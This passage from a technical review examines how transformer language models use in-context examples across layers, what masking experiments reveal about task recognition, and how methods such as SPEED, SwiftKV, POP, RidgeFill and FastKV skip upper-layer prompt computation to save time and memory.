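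The task is to infer a vector θ from examples of the form y = θ · x + noise. If θ follows a normal distribution, choosing each measurement after seeing the earlier results has no advantage, because the best measurements don't depend on those results. It helps when the possible values of θ form a tree. The first measurement then shows which main branch θ is on, and the next only has to distinguish its sub-branches. In an example with eight levels, measurements fixed in advance can resolve about 2.8 levels before noise hides the rest, while measurements chosen in turn can resolve about 5.6.

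The trained models behaved as predicted, though not optimally. With the tree, a model with several layers had a lower error than the best single-layer strategy Raj and Reddy could compute, but it did not do as well as their simple step-by-step strategy.

They then took an eight-layer model and replaced its attention keys, from a chosen layer upward, with keys computed for a different θ. The error was large when the replacement began early and the two values of θ separated near the root of the tree. It disappeared when the replacement began late or the two values were close together. This plateau resembles the ones from masking, but the task itself produces part of it, since the lower branches contribute less to θ and mistakes about them add less error.

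Some language tasks may have a similar structure. In translation, a model might first identify the task, then the target language, and then the level of formality. If so, a cut partway up the layers should make the model translate into the wrong language or at the wrong level of formality. Nobody has shown that language models recognize translation in this order.

### What the stage accounts predict

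Researchers have proposed several divisions of in-context learning into stages. They can be compared by what each predicts when the context is hidden from a given layer upward:

| Account | Low cut | Cut in the middle | High cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases: form a task vector, then apply it (Hendel and colleagues) | Fails | Fails until the vector is complete | Normal |
| Three phases: no influence, locating the task, task recognized (Sia and colleagues) | Near zero | Better with each extra layer | Normal |
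| Contextualize, then aggregate (Bakalova and colleagues) | Fails, though the examples already contain task information | Better as more of that information is collected | Normal once the last necessary head has read the examples |
| One stage per subtask (*Internal Chain-of-Thought*) | Fails | Does some steps and omits others | Normal once every subtask is recognized |

All four accounts predict a plateau, so finding one does not favor any of them. Sia and colleagues derived their three phases from the masking curve, so that curve cannot be used to test them. They assume, as in the two-phase account, that a model must first identify the task and then execute it.

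The middle column is more informative, but its average score can hide abrupt switches from failure to success. If different prompts switched at different layers, the average would still rise smoothly, so the wrong answers have to be examined individually. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* did this and found half-finished answers such as "slow" for "Slow", which a single task vector completed all at once would not produce.

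According to Bakalova and colleagues, the model identifies the task in the aggregation step, after the examples have exchanged information in the lower half of the model. Masking the whole context cannot separate these two steps. An experimenter could instead do separate runs that block, from a chosen layer upward, either only the links between examples or only the links from the examples to later positions. If Bakalova and colleagues are right, blocking the links between examples should become harmless at a lower layer than blocking the links to later positions.

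The three stages that Yan and colleagues suggest would produce the same masking curve as two phases would. Once the summary is complete, neither the middle nor the last layers need the context, so the curve is flat across the boundary between them. Changing the task part of the state should reveal the boundary, because the change should steer the answer in the middle layers but lose its selectivity near the output.

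These accounts are largely compatible. Aggregation could be how a task vector forms, and the part for "antonym" could be complete several layers before the part for "capital letter". They leave out any effect of the query on what the model reads from the examples. If a model searches its context, the plateau should begin at a higher layer for queries that take longer to process, such as a review with an ironic verdict. If it averages its context instead, the plateau should begin at the same layer for easy and difficult queries.

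## Savings in computation and fine-tuning

If a model no longer needs the examples above a certain layer, it can skip the computation for them there. Sia and colleagues used this idea to estimate how much computation a model could save. Several groups have since built systems that skip upper layers for the prompt. Most of these systems need more layers than the translation plateau suggests, and the time they save depends heavily on prompt length.

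### The estimate

Suppose a prompt has k examples and one query, and each example is as long as the query and its answer together. Call that length one unit. A model with n layers processes k + 1 units in every layer, so its total work is n(k + 1) units. If it drops the examples after layer r, the first r layers still process k + 1 units, but each of the n − r layers above processes only one. This saves (n − r)k units, and dividing by the total gives

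share saved ≈ (n − r)/n × k/(k + 1).

Sia and colleagues apply this formula to Llama 3.1 8B with n = 32, r = 14 and k = 5:

18/32 × 5/6 = 0.563 × 0.833 = 0.47.

The result is 47%, though the paper gives 45% in its abstract and about 50% in the section on efficiency. The uncertainty about r matters as much as this discrepancy, since a change of one layer in r changes the result by 2.6 points. GPT-Neo also has 32 layers but needs the examples until about layer 25, so it would save only about 18%. Adding examples increases the share saved, but the second factor can never exceed one, so Llama could not save more than 56%.

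Masking saves no computation, because the model computes each attention score before the mask cancels it. To save any, the model has to stop processing the example tokens after layer r, in the feed-forward blocks as well as in attention. This gives the same answer as masking, because past that layer the examples can affect the answer only through the attention that the mask blocks.

The formula also assumes that every token takes the same amount of computation, but attention takes more computation as the number of earlier tokens grows. If attention were all of the computation, the upper layers would save 35/36 of their computation instead of 5/6, and the total saving would be 55%. For a prompt with five short examples, most of the computation is in the feed-forward blocks, so the formula is close enough.

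The 47% is an estimate of skipped work, and Sia and colleagues did not time a model that skips it. At best, skipping that work would make the affected part of the computation 1/(1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.9 times as fast.

### Prefill, memory and decoding

Dropping the examples from the upper layers has three effects, which the formula's single figure does not separate. During prefill, the model does less arithmetic, so the first token of the answer comes sooner. The key-value cache is smaller because the upper layers store nothing for the examples. During decoding, each new token still passes through every layer, and the only saving is that the upper layers read fewer stored keys and values.

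Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding*, measured all three effects in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, SPEED, processes prompt tokens only in the first K layers, while the tokens of the answer go through all 32. The table compares the full model with K = 24:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Time to first token | Time per output token | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 78 → 63 ms | 24.1 → 24.2 ms | 0.14 → 0.11 GiB |
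| 32K | 2.9 → 2.2 s | 24.0 → 24.1 ms | 4.0 → 3.0 GiB |
| 64K | 7.7 → 5.8 s | 29.5 → 25.5 ms | 8.0 → 6.0 GiB |
| 128K | 22.9 → 17.2 s | 47.0 → 38.6 ms | 16.0 → 12.0 GiB |

At 128K tokens, the model produces its first token 33% faster and later tokens 22% faster. These percentages compare speeds, so the wait for the first token falls by 25%. The cache also shrinks by 25%, as expected from simple multiplication. One token's keys and values take up 4 KiB per layer in this model, so a full cache needs

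131,072 tokens × 32 layers × 4 KiB = 16 GiB,

and 24 layers need 12 GiB.

Decoding became faster only with prompts of 64K tokens or more. With shorter prompts, the model probably spends most of the time per token reading its weights, so a smaller cache makes little difference. Five translated sentence pairs are a few hundred tokens at most, far too few to make decoding faster.

Even the gain in prefill is small for a single short request. For a 1K-token prompt, a cut at K = 16 saves 30 milliseconds, while writing a 128-token answer takes about three seconds. A busy server benefits more because it can use the saved computation for other requests. Qiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *SwiftKV* that prompts at the data company Snowflake average 500 to 1,000 tokens and are about ten times as long as the answers. When their method let prompt tokens skip up to half the layers, a server could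 process up to twice as much text in the same time.

### When the examples are already in the cache

A translation service would probably use the same examples for every request. It could then process them once and keep them in the key-value cache. Over R requests, the full model would do kn units of work for the examples and n units for each query. Dropping the examples after layer r saves k(n − r) units, but only once, so

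share saved ≈ k(n − r) / [ n(k + R) ].

With the values for Llama, the saving is 47% for one request, 19% for ten and 3% for a hundred. Most of the estimated prefill saving therefore disappears when there are many requests, which is when a fixed set of examples is most natural.

The examples still take up less memory, filling 14 layers of cache instead of 32, and the upper layers do not have to attend to them while the model generates the answer. This could matter for a service that keeps many long prompts in memory, but the saving is negligible for five short sentence pairs.

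### How much of the prompt's depth a general model needs

To measure the effect on quality, Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 178,502 examples of instructions and answers. They trained one ordinary model and a separate model for each cutoff, using the same data, so that the upper layers could adapt to the missing prompt. They then tested the models on 11 benchmarks:

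| Layers that process the prompt | Average | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Math | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full model) | 51.4 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 74.6 | 46.6 | 36.1 |
| 28 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 57.0 | 75.2 | 46.6 | 34.9 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 75.5 | 42.9 | 32.3 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 40.6 | 29.9 |

With K = 24, the average fell by only 0.2 points. With K = 16, math dropped by 6 points and reasoning by almost 14, while code was affected much less. Part of the loss in reasoning came from DROP, a test with questions about a given paragraph, where the score fell from 51.7 to 35.9. The model has to take specific facts and numbers from the paragraph, so recognizing the type of question early would not be enough.

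Oh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the ordinary model's attention. At each layer l, they took the attention from the answer tokens to the tokens of the user's prompt, rescaled it to sum to one, and computed its entropy:

H(l) = − Σ over prompt tokens i of a(l, i) · log a(l, i).

Low attention entropy means that attention concentrates on a few prompt tokens. Entropy was lowest at layers 13 to 15 for math, reasoning, knowledge and instructions, and at layer 3 for code, which fits the small loss on code with K = 16. Layers 13 to 15 are also close to where the translation plateau begins in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the layer where attention is most selective need not be the last one that uses the prompt, since performance on math and reasoning still dropped when the prompt ended at layer 16.

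The upper layers also need attention among the answer tokens. When Oh and colleagues stopped answer tokens from attending to earlier answer tokens above layer 24, the average fell from 51.2 to 47.2.

Accuracy at K = 24 depended on training. On HotpotQA, a test that combines facts from several documents, the ordinary model answered 55.4% of questions correctly. Applying the cut without further training gave 55.3% at K = 28 but 37.5% at K = 24, whereas the model trained for K = 24 scored 55.4%. Oh and colleagues also fine-tuned the released Instruct model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After one pass through the training data, this model scored 59.5% with K = 24, compared with 60.8% for a full-depth model adapted in the same way.

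### The start token

The models in the benchmark table kept one prompt token visible at every layer, the start token, which is a marker placed before the text. Hiding it too lowered the average at K = 24 from 51.2 to 49.1. Because the causal mask prevents the start token from containing any information about the rest of the prompt, the 2.1-point drop did not come from losing task information.

If the entire prompt is missing from an upper layer, the first token of the answer can attend only to itself, with no other token to absorb surplus attention. This may destabilize the model. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, 10.3% of the answers ended in a repeated phrase when the start token was hidden at K = 24, and none did when it was visible. Making it visible also raised the score from 18.3 to 27.2. Less repetition does not fully explain this gain, because at K = 20 repetition almost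 never occurred on PopQA and the start token still raised the score from 20.0 to 26.2.

Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, ran a related test without retraining the models. On documents of up to 128K tokens, they restricted the upper half of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B to the last 4,096 tokens, which also hid the start token. Loss on tokens that the model could not simply copy from earlier text rose by 1.47 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about four. In Qwen3-8B, the loss rose by only 0.12 nats.

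Missing information probably does not explain most of Llama's loss, because the upper layers could still attend to thousands of recent tokens, and fewer than 1% of the scored tokens depended strongly on anything earlier. Losing the start token is a plausible cause, but Johnston and Smith did not test it by restoring that token alone.

If the mask covers the start token, the same disturbance may affect the translation curves, but the effect should be smaller than in SPEED because the heads can still attend to the query tokens. Researchers could measure the effect by recomputing the curves with the start token visible.

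### Filling the upper layers cheaply

Instead of hiding the prompt from the upper layers, a system can compute approximate keys and values for them. SwiftKV takes the state h(s) of each prompt token after some layer s and computes all the higher layers' keys and values directly from it:

keys and values at layer j = W(j) · h(s), for every j > s.

The prompt tokens then skip the rest of the upper layers. Computing the keys and values takes less than 1% of the arithmetic per prompt token in Llama 3.1 70B. Since the upper layers receive unfamiliar inputs, Qiao and colleagues retrain those layers' query, key and value weights to reproduce the original model's outputs. Retraining the 8B model took 680 million tokens and three hours on eight GPUs. Skipping a quarter of the layers lowered its average score by 0.1 points. With half the layers skipped, most models lost one or two points, but a Qwen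 model lost 7.4.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, do something similar without any training. Prompt tokens skip the last third of the layers, except for the final prompt token, which goes through all of them. Each skipped layer applies its own key and value weights to the state from below. To choose the layers, they multiplied each layer's contribution by a gate g, with separate gates for prefill and decoding, and estimated

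importance = average of (∂loss/∂g)².

The upper layers scored near zero in prefill but highest in decoding. When the prompt skipped 10 of the model's 32 layers, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points on average and solved 77% of a set of school math problems, compared with 80% for the full model. With an older method that removed a quarter of the layers in both phases, it solved less than 1%. The upper layers are therefore essential for writing the answer but contribute much less to processing the prompt.

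RidgeFill replaces the unchanged state with a prediction. For each upper layer l, it estimates the input from the state at the split as

A(l) · h(s) + b(l),

where a regression on ordinary text supplies the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l). The last few thousand prompt tokens still go through every layer. With the split at half depth, Llama's loss rose by 0.09 nats, compared with 0.56 when the upper layers used the unchanged state. Leaving the upper layers without any keys and values for the earlier text had cost 1.47. The linear prediction was worse than the unchanged state when the split came at three eighths of Llama's depth, so the method needs testing at each depth.

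*FastKV* (Jo, Song et al., 2025) drops most tokens but keeps the ones that seem important. In Llama 3.1 8B, all prompt tokens pass through the layers up to layer 15, and then only the 20% that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt continue. FastKV separately decides how much of each layer's cache to keep for decoding. Prefill became up to 1.82 times as fast and decoding up to 2.87 times as fast, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy on a set of long-document tasks.

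Jo and colleagues compared which 512 tokens received the most attention at each layer of Llama. In the lower layers, this set changed quickly from one layer to the next, so they kept the whole prompt there to avoid dropping tokens that later layers use. Above layer 15, the set was much more stable, because the upper layers still attend to the prompt but tend to attend to the same small part of it. To choose the layer at which to start dropping tokens, they tried different layers on sample inputs and looked for an early one that kept the model's final states close to those of the full model.

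| System | What the upper layers have for skipped prompt tokens | Training | Share of layers that process the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | Nothing, apart from the start token | Fine-tuning | 75% at K = 24 |
| FastKV | Nothing, but 20% of tokens continue | None | About half |
| SwiftKV | Keys and values from an earlier state | Retraining of some weights | 50–75% |
| POP | Keys and values from an earlier state | None | About two thirds |
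| RidgeFill | Keys and values from a predicted state | None, only a regression | 25–63% |

Oh and colleagues timed SwiftKV and POP in their own setup, with the prompt going through 24 of 32 layers. At 128K tokens, both produced the first token about as fast as SPEED did. Neither sped up decoding, because their upper layers still read keys and values for every prompt token. Their caches took 14 and 16 GiB, compared with 12 GiB for SPEED. Filling the upper layers' caches for every prompt token therefore mainly saves prefill time, while leaving prompt tokens out of those caches can also save memory and decoding time.

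Skipping arithmetic can save less time than expected. At 128K tokens, SPEED skips a quarter of the work and reaches the expected speedup of 1.33. RidgeFill skips 42% of the multiplications in Qwen3.8-27B at 120K tokens, which should make prefill 1.72 times as fast, but Johnston and Smith measured a speedup of only 1.28. They suggest that the hardware is used less efficiently when the tokens processed in full are scattered through the prompt.

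Choosing tokens by attention can also cause problems when several questions share a cache. One version of RidgeFill runs every layer on the 10% of prompt tokens that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt. When Johnston and Smith made this selection without the question, success at finding planted facts fell by 16 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 14 in Qwen3.5-9B. FastKV also selects tokens using attention from the end of the prompt, so it may keep the wrong ones for a later question. A fixed cutoff like SPEED's avoids this problem.

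Some newer models have a similar saving built in. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is trained from the start with upper layers that take their keys and values from a middle layer. *DepthGraft* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the keys and values of the top third of the layers from pairs of lower layers. This cut prefill time and cache size by about a third, and the paper's 16-billion-parameter model scored better than an ordinary one on several benchmarks. Dropping the examples after a middle layer would save less prefill work in such models, since they already skip most of the upper layers' computation for the prompt.

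### Why general cutoffs lie deeper than the translation plateau

Llama 3.1 8B can translate into French with the examples hidden from about layer 16 onward, but SPEED needs 24 layers to stay close to full performance on a broad set of tasks. Without training for the cutoff, 24 layers were too few for answering questions about documents. The two experiments hide different things, so these results don't contradict the translation result.

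The most important difference is that SPEED hides the whole prompt from the upper layers, while in the translation test those layers still had access to the source sentence. The model needs that sentence for many more layers than it needs the examples. A cutoff for the whole prompt therefore has to come after the last layer where the query is needed, even if the model recognized the task much earlier.

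A general prompt may also contain the facts needed for the answer, as in HotpotQA, where the documents provide the answer itself and not just an example of the task. A single cutoff for all uses has to suit the one that needs the most layers, so math and reasoning set the limit even if code would work with fewer.

In *Probe and Skip*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped attention from updating the state of every prompt token except the last in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy changed little. Accuracy fell sharply when they stopped the last token's updates as well. In those layers, the earlier tokens needed little further updating, but the last token still needed information from them. This agrees with the freezing tests by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, and it explains how SwiftKV can skip half the layers when processing the prompt with little loss in Llama. SwiftKV still provides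 the keys and values that attention uses in the skipped layers.

FastKV prunes prompt tokens near the translation plateau but still passes a fifth of the prompt to the upper layers. That fifth can include the query and the facts the model needs, so FastKV's success does not show that the model has finished processing the prompt by layer 15.

A system designed for translation could drop only the examples after a middle layer and process the source sentence at every layer. Sia and colleagues' formula describes this case, whereas SPEED, SwiftKV and POP do not treat the examples and the query differently. Such a system could probably use an earlier cutoff than SPEED, but it would have to identify which part of the prompt is the query.

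### Fine-tuning one layer at a time

If the lower and middle layers identify the task, a small change there might make a model translate without any examples. Sia and colleagues tested this by applying LoRA to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/ρ) · B · A,

where B and A are thin matrices and ρ is their rank. With ρ = 8 and α = 32, training changes only B and A. Sia and colleagues added them to the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads, which has 4,096 rows and columns. Each run therefore trained 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers in a model with 8 billion. They repeated this for every layer, for the base and Instruct versions, and for both directions between English and French.

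The training data consisted of 400 or 800 sentence pairs without instructions. That few pairs could hardly teach the models French, so any improvement should come from getting them to use the translation ability they already had. Before training, the models scored near zero because they continued in the source language.

With 800 pairs, training any layer helped somewhat, but the early and middle layers worked best. The most effective layer came before the stretch where the masking curve rises. With 400 pairs, training worked mainly in layers 10 to 15 for translation into English and failed at every layer for translation into French. The failure for French is consistent with English being the model's default language, since training would then have to overcome a stronger tendency to produce English.

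Sia and colleagues conclude that the most trainable layers lie just before the recognition point. The match is only approximate, because the plateau for translation into English begins at about layer 13, in the middle of layers 10 to 15. They used only two random seeds and did not tune the training settings, so a different learning rate might have made 400 pairs enough for French.

The result could also occur if these layers do not recognize the task in an ordinary run. A trained change in a single layer may act like the function vectors of Todd and colleagues, which also have almost no effect near the top of the model. In that case, the experiment shows where a small change toward translation still has enough layers above it to take effect, not where the model normally identifies the task.

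For a service with one fixed task, this kind of fine-tuning could save more than masking, because the prompt no longer needs examples at any layer. Setting r to zero in the earlier formula gives a saving of k/(k + 1), or 83% of the work with five examples. However, the service needs hundreds of sentence pairs instead of five, and a separate set of trained weights for each task. As before, the saving shrinks if the examples are already in a shared cache.

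Skipping upper layers for the prompt can also speed up fine-tuning. In a LoRA experiment by Oh and colleagues, training took 8 hours and 19 minutes with the full model, 6 hours and 26 minutes with K = 24, and 4 hours and 13 minutes with K = 16.
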